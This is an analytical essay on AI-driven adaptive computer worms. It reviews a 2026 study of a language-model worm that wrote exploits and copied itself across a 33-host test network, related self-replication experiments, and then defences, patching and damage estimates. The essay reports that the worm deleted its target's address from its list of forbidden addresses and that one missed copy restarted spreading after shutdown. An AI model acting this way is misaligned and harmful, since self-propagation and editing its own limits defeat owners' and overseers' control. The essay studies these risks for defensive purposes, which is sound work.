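A conventional worm can carry many exploits, but each works only in situations its author foresaw. If a host responds unexpectedly, the worm usually fails there and moves on.

The adaptive worm uses an AI model to examine the information a host exposes, identify a possible weakness and write an attack for it. If the attack fails, the worm tries something else. It can look up published flaws, and it can also find unpublished weaknesses that result from how an owner set up a particular machine. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the study, gave reused passwords and badly configured databases as examples in an interview in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026). He said owners could stop an older worm by fixing the few flaws it used, but to stop this kind they would have to anticipate every vulnerability their devices might have.

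The prototype doesn't look for zero-days, although the strongest models can. Guan and colleagues argue that most real attacks don't need zero-days because so many machines have known flaws or careless settings.

The paper also stresses that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs its model on computers it has taken over. Older worms also used their victims' computers to spread, but this one can tailor its attack to each victim at no extra cost to the attacker.

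### The test network

The 33 hosts were virtual machines set up to resemble a company's network. Twenty-five were Linux servers and workstations, five of which represented machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models. Four were Windows servers, and the other four imitated small devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor.

Linux ran on 29 of the 33 hosts, including the small devices, in five distributions. There were no Macs or phones. The hosts' vulnerabilities varied much more than their operating systems. The researchers had planted at least one in every host, choosing from lists of weaknesses that attackers commonly use, and few hosts could be entered in exactly the same way. Only one host, a Windows server, had the flaw that WannaCry exploited, so WannaCry could have infected only 3% of the network.

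The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. Guan and colleagues have not named the model and withheld other details that would help someone build a similar worm.

Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers did not rely on its logs alone and also checked each host from outside. More than once, the worm found the list of addresses it was forbidden to attack and deleted its target's address. It could not change the outer barriers, which kept it inside the test network.

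### What the worm reached

| Stage | Average hosts per run | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm took over the host | 23.1 | 70% |
| Copy of the worm running on the host | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, so it is probably the share of hosts taken over among those whose vulnerability the worm had identified. The host counts are therefore safer to use than the percentage.

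Copies of the worm made further copies for up to seven generations, though only two runs got that far. The run illustrated in the paper reached 27 hosts in five generations, well above the average.

Taking over a host was the hardest step. Guan and colleagues report that 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded, but their results for individual hosts add up to 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%. The most likely explanation is that the 44% leaves out attempts in which the worm never found the flaw. It found the flaw in 82% of attempts, and 44% of 82% is 36%, which is close to the 34% from the host results.

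Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, estimates that an attack has about a 37% chance of succeeding from start to finish, by multiplying the rates for finding the flaw, exploiting it and copying the worm. The 53% exploitation rate is an average that weights every host equally, regardless of how many attempts each took. Weighting every attempt equally gives about 30% overall, because 34% of attempts led to a takeover and 88% of takeovers led to a running copy.

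Success varied a good deal by type of host. The next table adds up the results for individual hosts over all 15 runs. It leaves out ten runs for one GPU host, which a set-up error had made impossible to exploit.

| Kind of host | Hosts | Attempts | Takeovers | Success per attempt | Chance of takeover within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux servers and workstations | 20 | 657 | 200 | 30% | 67% |
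| Linux hosts standing for GPU machines | 5 | 108 | 56 | 52% | 86% |
| Windows servers | 4 | 140 | 31 | 22% | 52% |
| Small devices | 4 | 91 | 50 | 55% | 83% |

The Windows servers were the hardest for the worm to compromise. Guan and colleagues think this is because the model was trained on less text about command-line control of Windows than of Linux. In eight of the 15 runs, the worm compromised the server that had the flaw WannaCry used, so it was less reliable there than a well-made fixed exploit would be. But the test included only four Windows hosts, and they may have been harder to compromise because of the particular flaws planted on them.

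Three hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The worm took over these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), which is higher than its overall rate. For two of the flaws, it had published instructions for exploiting them, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. This shows that someone can add a newly published exploit to such a worm without retraining the model or rewriting the worm. That casts doubt on premise 4, which requires defenders to close holes faster than attackers add new ones.

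### Why trying again did not always work

Copies of the worm kept retrying hosts they had failed to enter, and Guan and colleagues attribute much of the spread to these repeated attempts. The spread still slowed as the remaining hosts proved harder to enter. If every attempt had had an independent 44% chance of success, the worm would have had an 82% chance of entering a host within three attempts (1 − 0.56³) and a 94% chance within five. A week would then have been enough to infect nearly the whole network.

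The failures were concentrated on a few hosts. Six of the 33 hosts took up 310 of the 996 attempts, and only 19 of those 310 (6%) succeeded, compared with 46% of attempts on the other 27 hosts. The most resistant host had the flaw behind the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The worm attacked it 54 times over the 15 runs, or about 3.6 times per run. If each attempt had independently had a 44% chance of success, the worm should have compromised this host in about 13 runs, but it did so in only one.

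Five of the six resistant hosts ran web applications, and the sixth was a Windows server. That fits the paper's finding that the worm did worst on web applications, Windows and stolen passwords. But two of the three hosts that the worm compromised in every run were also web targets, so the kind of target poorly predicts whether a host will resist.

All the copies used the same model, so they probably had the same limitations. In two-thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the worm had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable approach, but the attack it wrote contained mistakes. In another quarter, it could not find exactly where on the host the flaw was. Having another copy try again helps if the first attempt failed by chance, but much less if the model can't do the task.

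The worm could enter some hosts only with a password it had found on another machine, so a failure on one host could protect another.

More time would have helped the worm somewhat. A host infected in one of 15 week-long runs might last about 15 weeks on average before infection if the worm kept attacking at the same rate. This only delays infection, but it gives the owner enough time to install most patches.

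### No uniform network for comparison

Diversity didn't confine the worm to a few hosts in this experiment. But Guan and colleagues report no run on a network of identical hosts, so the experiment can't show how much diversity slowed the worm or reduced its reach.

A uniform network could have done better or worse than the mixed one, depending on which host it copied. If all 33 hosts had been copies of one that was captured in every run, the worm would probably have captured them all. If they had all been copies of the most resistant host, the 66 attempts the worm made in an average run would have captured about one. As with the choice between one platform and two, a mixed network avoids both extremes. The comparison would also depend on whether the worm could reuse a successful attack, which might let it capture every other host in a uniform network at once. In a mixed network, it has to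 start again with each host.

The test network came closest to being uniform in one run, when the researchers accidentally packaged the worm with a file of administrator passwords for every host. The hosts still ran different software, but anyone with the file could log in to all of them, which made them a monoculture in Geer's sense. The worm found the passwords, its copies shared them, and it spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers shut down every copy except one they had missed, which passed the passwords on again and started a second wave. They left this run out of their results, and it was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that diversity had been slowing the worm and that one shared password file was enough to undo the effect.

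A conventional worm with many built-in attacks would have been another useful comparison. Ten of the 33 hosts had a published flaw that let an outsider in, so a worm carrying ten fixed exploits might have entered all ten. The adaptive worm took over about seven of these per run, and about 15 of the other 23. Adaptation therefore seems to have accounted for most of its reach. The true share is smaller than those figures suggest, because older methods, such as Mirai's use of factory passwords or NotPetya's use of stolen logins, would have worked on some of the 23. The researchers had also given the worm a working login on at least two hosts.

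Without these comparisons, the fairest reading is that the worm did what an attacker with about 20 different attacks could have done to this network. According to the diversity argument, a worm with a single exploit should reach about 3% of a network where nearly every host needs its own attack. This worm reached 62%, and nobody had to write the 20 attacks. That is strong evidence against relying on premise 3, at least for flaws that are already public or come from careless configuration.

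### How much the test conditions matter

Every host had a planted flaw, so the vulnerable share, *f*, was 100% by design. The hosts had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no intrusion detection. The network was flat, meaning every host could contact every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say that even basic segmentation would have limited the worm's reach substantially.

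They acknowledge these limits, but argue that the limits apply to their prototype and not to the kind of threat it represents. This argument is convincing for the failures caused by the model, because a model that writes better code will make fewer mistakes in its attacks, and open-weight models rapidly improved at writing code during 2026.

The argument is weaker for hosts that have no usable flaw. If only one host in five had one, the worm would reach about 12% of the network instead of 62%, assuming the same rate of success. It made about three attempts for each takeover in the test, and would need about 15 if it could not tell in advance which hosts had a usable flaw. It would probably struggle to tell, since in the test it often reported flaws that did not exist. A better model would waste less time on hosts without a usable flaw and might find flaws that nobody knew about, but how often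 it would succeed on well-maintained machines is unknown, and this experiment was not designed to measure it.

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, made a similar criticism in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026). Agee called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment", and said the study did not show that the attack would work reliably in even a minimally defended company. Agee also thought the worm's scanning and repeated failures were noisy enough for basic monitoring to detect. The worm's roughly 44 failed attempts per run support this, but the researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding. Matsuoka likewise considers the study stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

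Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University (not the Marcus Hutchins who stopped WannaCry) called the claim that such a worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading". He said that any connected device with vulnerable software has always been at risk, and that the usual advice about patches and passwords still applies.

Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, took the opposite view, saying that nobody can escape such an attack by patching: "Patch one hole, and it finds another." Guan and colleagues report no run in which they patched a host's planted flaw to see whether the worm would find another way in, so the experiment did not test his claim. They do show, more narrowly, that patching one host's flaw doesn't protect a neighbour with a different one. Hutchins' advice also remains sound for any single owner, because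 the worm can't infect a host with no usable flaw. It protects a whole network less well, because the worm can still spread through the hosts whose owners did not follow the advice.

David Lie, who gave the researchers comments on their paper but was not directly involved in the study, called it a "wake-up call" in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026).

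The worm was far slower than Slammer. It took about five days to reach half of the network, because each host required hundreds of requests to the model. Its growth was roughly linear at first, without the exponential rise seen in Code Red. This may be partly because all 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network, which limited each run to about ten requests at a time, however many copies of the worm it had.

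This arrangement also meant the worm never had to install its own model during the main runs. The researchers tested that step separately on the five GPU hosts and gave the worm the administrator passwords. It got a working model and a new copy of itself running in 22 of 32 attempts, and a copy that relied on a model elsewhere in 30 of 32. The claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computers therefore relies on results from two experiments, and the worm never completed the whole cycle in a single run. A real worm that started with one GPU would probably have been slower than the prototype.

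### Other experiments with self-copying models

No outside group appears to have repeated the study. Guan and colleagues are not releasing their code, but they plan to let vetted researchers apply for access. Two other experiments partly overlap with the study.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research had published the first of them a month earlier, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into a host through a flaw in a web application and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. The tests covered four classes of flaw.

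| Model carrying out the attack | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open, runs on one GPU) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open, larger) | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |

Both commercial companies' models improved greatly within about one generation, and the small open model did as well as GPT-5.4. This supports the view that the weaknesses in the June worm's model were temporary. Unlike the main runs of the June study, these attempts required the model to install a copy of itself or another model on the host it had just entered.

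Copies could also make further copies. Euronews (2026) reports that the small Qwen model spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. Each step took under an hour on average, far less than the June worm needed, but the researchers had deliberately made each target computer vulnerable. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed this out and added that the models had been told to replicate and given the tools to do it. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, described the result as "a worm with a planner attached".

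The June worm depended on finding hosts with powerful GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which researchers at Anthropic tested whether a worm's model could run on cheap household devices instead. They split a model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. None of the boxes had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it slowly.

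In a separate test, they released a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is much too large for such devices. Smaller models managed many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. In October, Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expect a worm built on small models to double its infections only every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

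Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", because the target machines required no password. This is a fair criticism of how the experiment tested breaking in. The eight machines were also all of one kind, so capturing them did not test the effect of host diversity.

In another Anthropic test, more relevant to diversity, a model with nine billion parameters had to get an AI model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Conventional worms, such as Morris's, could not spread between different types of machine unless their authors had prepared a version for each. An AI-driven worm would still have to get into an unfamiliar device first, but Zhou and Freeman note that it could figure out the device for itself.

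## What still limits a worm that adapts

If a worm can work out an attack for whatever host it encounters, the number of platforms in use does little to limit its spread. The worm still needs to contact each host, go unnoticed for long enough, have somewhere to run its model, and find a flaw it can exploit. AI affects each of these limits differently.

### Hosts the worm cannot contact

Segmentation divides a network so that a host can contact only a few others. Zero trust requires every machine and user to prove their identity for each request, even inside the company. Guan and colleagues propose wider use of both to slow AI-driven worms, but their test network had neither.

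A worm can't attack a machine it has no route to, however capable its model is. But most segmented networks leave some routes open, because people need to reach the file server or the payroll system. Suppose each segment of a company's network has ten permitted connections to other segments, and a worm has a 5% chance of getting through any one of them. An infected segment then infects 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak stays small. If a better model raises the chance to 20%, the average becomes 2 and the worm can spread through the company. AI therefore weakens segmentation at the permitted connections, but removing half of them lowers the average to 1, which is low enough for the outbreak to die out.

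The machines that enforce the divisions are also targets. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, reports that espionage groups deliberately attacked routers and the gateways through which staff connect from home. These devices usually can't run monitoring software. Other intruders stole access keys from cloud software companies and used them to enter customers' systems, a route that divisions inside a customer's network don't block.

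Ransomware groups also attacked hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual machines on one physical machine. They could disable all the virtual machines at once by encrypting the underlying storage, even if the machines could not contact one another. Kutscher recommends restricting access to hypervisors as tightly as possible and keeping backups outside the company's main login system.

### A slow and noisy intruder

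The worm in the June 2026 test took about five days to reach half of its network. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. If defenders took that long to notice the worm, it would already have done most of its spreading. This comparison slightly understates defenders' chances, because many of those intruders were trying to hide, while the worm made dozens of failed attacks. Defenders are also getting better at detecting intrusions without outside help, and victims found the first evidence internally in 52% of cases, compared with 43% in 2024.

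The noise may not last, since a real attacker would add the concealment that the June worm lacked. According to Kutscher, two families of malware seen in 2025, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, already query language models while running to avoid detection. Skilled intruders can stay hidden for much longer than two weeks. In espionage cases the median time before detection was 122 days, and one back door on network equipment went unnoticed for nearly 400. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Mandiant nevertheless did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributed most breaches to ordinary human and organisational failures.

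An adaptive worm is also harder to block with a single rule than Slammer was, because it may attack each host differently. Defenders have to look for unusual behaviour instead, such as a printer that starts logging in to servers. They may also notice the traffic from copies on weak machines, which keep sending queries to the machines that run the model. A worm could attack less often to avoid attention, but that would give owners more time to patch.

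### Somewhere to run the model

Code Red could run on any server it infected, but the June worm needed some hosts with a GPU to run its AI model. Guan and colleagues designed it in two tiers. The worm installs its own copy of the model on hosts with a GPU, and copies of the worm on weaker hosts send their queries there. They point out that such a worm has no single point of control that defenders could remove to stop it. But if few hosts on a network have GPUs, cleaning those hosts would leave every other copy of the worm unable to plan new attacks.

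Five of the 33 test hosts, or 15%, represented GPU machines, which is probably a larger share than in an ordinary office. In the test, two GPUs per run handled about ten requests at a time. At that rate, if only 1% of hosts had a GPU, 1,000 infected hosts would share ten GPUs and could make about 50 requests at a time. The shortage would slow the worm but wouldn't directly reduce the number of hosts it could enter. The delay would again give people more time to patch.

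This limit is weakening as small models improve and as researchers learn to split a model across cheap devices. An attacker can also avoid it by renting computers to run the model, although the rental company could then shut the worm down. The limit applies only to a worm that must use a model while it spreads, so an attacker who uses AI to prepare a large repertoire of attacks before release doesn't need a GPU on any victim's machine.

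### The race to patch

A worm that needs no GPU and produces no detectable activity still needs flaws to exploit. Google's researchers measure the time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this time averaged 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that exploitation began before the patch was available.

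This average covers only flaws that somebody exploited. A few zero-days used long before their patches were released can pull it below zero, so a negative average does not mean that attackers exploit most flaws before they are patched. As far as anyone knows, most flaws are never exploited.

Owners have become slower to patch their systems. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US government lists as known to have been exploited. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of these flaws fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, according to CyberScoop. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes the underlying data, more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys, as showing defenders working harder and still falling behind. The typical organisation had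 about 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier. AI was probably not the cause, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes.

Suppose owners patch the same share of the remaining vulnerable hosts each day, and half of all hosts are patched 43 days after the fix is released. On day 59, when WannaCry struck, 39% would still be exposed, compared with 95% on day three. A worm that turned a published flaw into an exploit by day three would therefore find nearly two and a half times as many vulnerable hosts as one that arrived on day 59.

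Faster patching and faster cleaning both lower the worm's reproduction number, which is the number of contacts an infected host makes per day, times the share of contacted hosts that are vulnerable, times the number of days before the infected host's owner cleans it. In the following example, each copy of a slow adaptive worm attacks two hosts a day and gets into any host with a usable flaw.

| Hosts with a usable flaw | Days before cleaning | Reproduction number | Reach |
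|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 2.8 | 9.2% |
| 10% | 7 | 1.4 | 5.1% |
| 5% | 14 | 1.4 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.8 | No outbreak |
| 5% | 7 | 0.7 | No outbreak |

Halving either the cleaning time or the number of flawed hosts halves the reproduction number, and doing both stops the worm. Patching also protects individual hosts, since a host without a flaw can't be infected even if the outbreak continues.

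The example works only because the worm is slow. If each copy attacked 1,000 hosts a day, the reproduction number in the first row would be 1,400, and owners would have to clean infected hosts within about 14 minutes to stop the worm. Faster models and hardware would reduce this slowness, which is the adaptive worm's greatest weakness.

The table also assumes that a cleaned host is safe. A conventional worm can't return once the owner has fixed the flaw it used, but an adaptive worm may find another. If every cleaned host remains open to attack, the worm still needs a reproduction number above 1 to spread, but it then persists instead of running out of hosts. In the simplest model, the infected share of the hosts it can enter settles at 1 − 1/*R*, which is 64% for the first row.

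### What defenders have fixed with AI

Software makers can use the same models as attackers, but they can also search their own code before releasing it, and one fix protects every user who installs it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

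The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws across all partners between April and July. How many they have fixed is unknown, because fewer than half of the partners in Anthropic's survey said how many flaws they had patched (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

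The results for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, are easier to check. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
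| Fix released | 629 |

Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the reported flaws. Some of the reports were recent, because Anthropic had opened a scanning service for open-source projects only in October. But Anthropic notes that a released fix may not be widely installed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, and reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain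 some of its tone, but even by the higher count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

The slow step in patching is now human work. Companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an Anthropic tool for scanning their own code, partly because they did not have to wait for volunteers. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems working alone found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and correctly patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task, which shows that patching can become cheap too, though planted flaws may be easier than natural ones.

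Another approach is to remove whole classes of flaw. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent errors like the buffer overflow in FreeBSD that gave Mythos Preview full control of a server. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its engineers began writing new code in such languages. Most old code is still in unsafe languages, but AI could make translating it affordable. Programmers can go further with formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think this may be realistic for some well-equipped companies.

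Neither method prevents a weak password or a mistake in the specification. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew by November of only two that attackers had exploited. One let outsiders insert commands into a website's database, and the other let them forge a login session. Neither was a memory error, so a memory-safe rewrite alone would not have removed them.

### When more investment favours defence

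Whether such efforts can eventually succeed depends partly on how many flaws there are to find. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of attacks through undiscovered flaws (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019), growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which on average number

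100 *p*(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 10% that is nine flaws, because neither side finds many. The number rises to 25 at 50%, then falls to nine at 90% and about one at 99%. Since the number of flaws is finite, defenders eventually leave few for anyone else to find.

Defenders gain little from this, though, until both sides have found nearly all the flaws, because an attacker needs only one good one. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, the chance that at least one is left for the attacker is still 63%. It falls to about 10% only when both find 99.9%. So the argument is most convincing for small, stable programs with few flaws, and less so for a large operating system.

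The calculation also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders know about it. Defenders have so far fixed only 12% of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source reports. If both sides found 99% of flaws and defenders fixed 12% of those they found, attackers could use about 87 of every 100. The share fixed should rise with time, but Murphy and Stone note that new features bring new flaws, and that fixes can too. They also cite Lohn (2025), who expects in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that AI will produce more products to defend, and more complex ones, while helping designers make them less vulnerable.

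### Those who patch late or never

Murphy and Stone's more basic objection is that many defenders do not invest in security. They call such companies "trailing-edge organizations". In a 2025 UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. This neglect was often rational, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks on these companies cheap enough to be worthwhile. Murphy and Stone expect the companies to spend more on security, but mostly after suffering substantial damage.

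Some devices never get a patch, because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or the owner doesn't know they contain software. If 5% of hosts are like this, better patching of the others can't bring the vulnerable share below 5%. Owners can still replace these devices or cut them off from the rest of the network, so segmentation matters most for devices that don't get patched.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers with little time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. According to Cornelißen, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings and was left with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck says that of 34 published reports in a later batch, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Since late October, curl has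 accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, citing an "avalanche" of them.

Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own project does this, and by its own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. That is a small sample, and careful checking limits the number of reports. Money may help too. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers.

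Even if AI favours defence in the long run, a dangerous period comes first, as Anthropic itself says, because its models now find flaws much faster than people fix them. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Each patch makes the software safer, but attackers can also use it to find the old flaw. A customer who takes 43 days to install the patch is exposed for most of that time to anyone who can build an exploit in three days. Finding and fixing more flaws may therefore increase the danger at first for those who patch slowly.

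### One guarded platform or many neglected ones

All of this favours platforms with large security teams and automatic updates, which rare platforms seldom have. Murphy and Stone observe that the largest technology companies' security spending also protects their customers, such as people who use Apple's devices or run their services on Google's computers. A company that replaces ten neglected systems with one of these companies' platforms may therefore be safer, even though it has less diversity.

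Suppose ten platforms each have a tenth of all hosts, and 30% of the hosts on each have an exploitable flaw because patches arrive late. If all hosts instead ran one well-maintained platform, 5% would have such a flaw. A fast worm with one exploit reaches at most 3% of hosts in the mixed population and 5% in the uniform one, so diversity still limits it more. An adaptive worm that can attack every flawed host reaches 30% of the mixed population but only 5% of the uniform one, so good maintenance matters far more than diversity against that worm.

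These figures are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact values. It happens whenever the worm can use nearly all the flaws and the single platform is clearly better maintained. Real monocultures have not always met the second condition, as many Windows machines were unpatched in 2017.

The usual reply is that large companies do get breached, and Murphy and Stone write that such a breach can affect millions or billions of users. They give the example of Microsoft, which hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into in 2023. US government reviewers called the company's security culture "inadequate". An attacker who gained control of a dominant platform's update service could reach nearly every host, including the fully patched ones, and the faulty CrowdStrike update showed how quickly changes sent through such a service can take effect.

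Suppose an adaptive worm appears every year, and the single platform's guard fails completely in one year out of 100. The platform then loses an average of about 6% of its hosts a year, still far below the neglected mixture's 30%, but it loses every host in the year the guard fails. A company might reasonably choose the lower average because it can restore its systems with outside help. A society has less outside help if all its hosts fail at once.

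The neglected mixture doesn't reliably limit a worm's spread either, because a worm with a zero-day for each of the ten platforms could also reach every host. Two equally well-kept platforms would be better than either arrangement. If each had the same 5% of flawed hosts and the same one-in-100 chance of complete failure each year, the average loss would still be about 6%, but both would fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years. That requires two organisations able to guard a platform well, and no shared component or update service that could cause both platforms to fail together.

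## From machines reached to harm done

In the comparison between one guarded platform and ten neglected ones, every infected host counted as equally bad. That keeps the arithmetic simple, but limiting the number of infected hosts limits harm only if harm grows with that number.

### A worst case from 2004

Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had worked on the studies of Code Red and Slammer, made that assumption in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004). They speculated that a single worm could do $50 billion or more of direct damage in the United States. They imagined an attacker with the resources of a state and a zero-day in Windows' file-sharing service, and a payload that destroyed data and damaged some hardware. WannaCry and NotPetya later attacked the same service, but they used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

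Weaver and Paxson calculated the total loss by multiplying the number of infected machines by an average loss per machine, covering lost working time, repairs, lost data and damaged hardware. A loss of $50 billion corresponds to 50 million machines at $1,000 each, or 25 million at $2,000.

Some network operators were unconvinced. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a thread on the North American network operators' mailing list (NANOG), one poster gave the paper's range as $52 billion to $103 billion and asked how much a worm would really add, since some people rebuild their Windows computers a few times a year anyway. This is a reasonable point about home computers, but a much weaker one about a company that has to rebuild all its machines at once.

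The estimate covers direct damage only. If a factory stops because a worm has disabled its supplier's computers, the factory's loss is not in the total. The multiplication also means that doubling the number of infected machines always doubles the estimated damage.

The imagined worm's $50 billion in damage would have been about 0.4% of American output in 2004. That would make it severe under a proposal by insurance scholars, cited by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which applies the term to a single cyber event costing between 0.2% and 2% of a country's output. Russia's reported losses from all cyberattacks in 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, came to 0.12% of its output.

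### The price of an infected machine

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that had many victims and an estimated cost of more than $800 million each in 2025 dollars (*Rewriting History*, 2026). Five of them are worms whose infections researchers or police also counted, so dividing the cost by the count gives a rough loss per host.

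| Worm | Hosts infected | Estimated loss at the time | Loss per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 359,000 | $2.25 billion | About $6,300 |
| Slammer | At least 75,000 | $1 billion | Up to $13,000 |
| Conficker | Several million, perhaps over ten million | $9.1 billion | About $900 to $3,000 |
| WannaCry | 200,000–300,000 | $4 billion | $13,000 to $20,000 |
| NotPetya | Tens of thousands | $10 billion | Over $100,000 |

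The cost per infected host, shown in the last column, varies at least thirtyfold, so harm is not proportional to the number of hosts infected. At $1,000 per machine, NotPetya would have cost less than $100 million, about a hundredth of the usual estimate.

The harm each worm caused depended partly on what it did. Conficker's operators mostly left infected machines working, whereas NotPetya destroyed data across whole company networks, so firms could not trade. Slammer had no payload, and much of the harm it caused was to people whose machines it never infected.

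### Where the loss figures come from

Part of the variation is probably error. Johansmeyer worked from 93 published estimates. The sources that cover the most events are popular articles about the worst viruses in history, and these articles tend to repeat one another. He calls his own figure for Chernobyl, a 1998 virus, "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

The 24 events add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, and three email worms, Klez, SoBig and MyDoom, account for more than half. Johansmeyer had to choose between conflicting figures for each worm and was guided by those of mi2g, a security firm whose method he could not find and which other experts accused of spreading fear. Estimates for MyDoom run from $4 billion to mi2g's $38.5 billion, but the message on the operators' list gives mi2g's figure as $22.6 billion.

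Johansmeyer argues that if the totals are exaggerated, his view that cyber losses are manageable is stronger, because the true losses are even smaller. But some of his figures look too low. His $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, is the top of the range that its owner, UnitedHealth, expected to lose. It leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that went unpaid. His four most recent events total $5.3 billion in the 2026 paper but $8 billion to $10 billion in his *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025).

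The $10 billion figure for NotPetya's damage is a White House estimate. Johansmeyer also found a figure of $8 billion, which he traced to an offhand remark of his own at an insurance workshop. He cites a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from Welburn and Strong's *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (2021), a study of how cyber risk spreads between firms, but sets it aside.

The victims' own reports are a partial check. Maersk put its cost at up to $300 million, according to Fortune (2018), and the drug company Merck reported $870 million. The costs for these two companies and four other large victims total about $2.3 billion.

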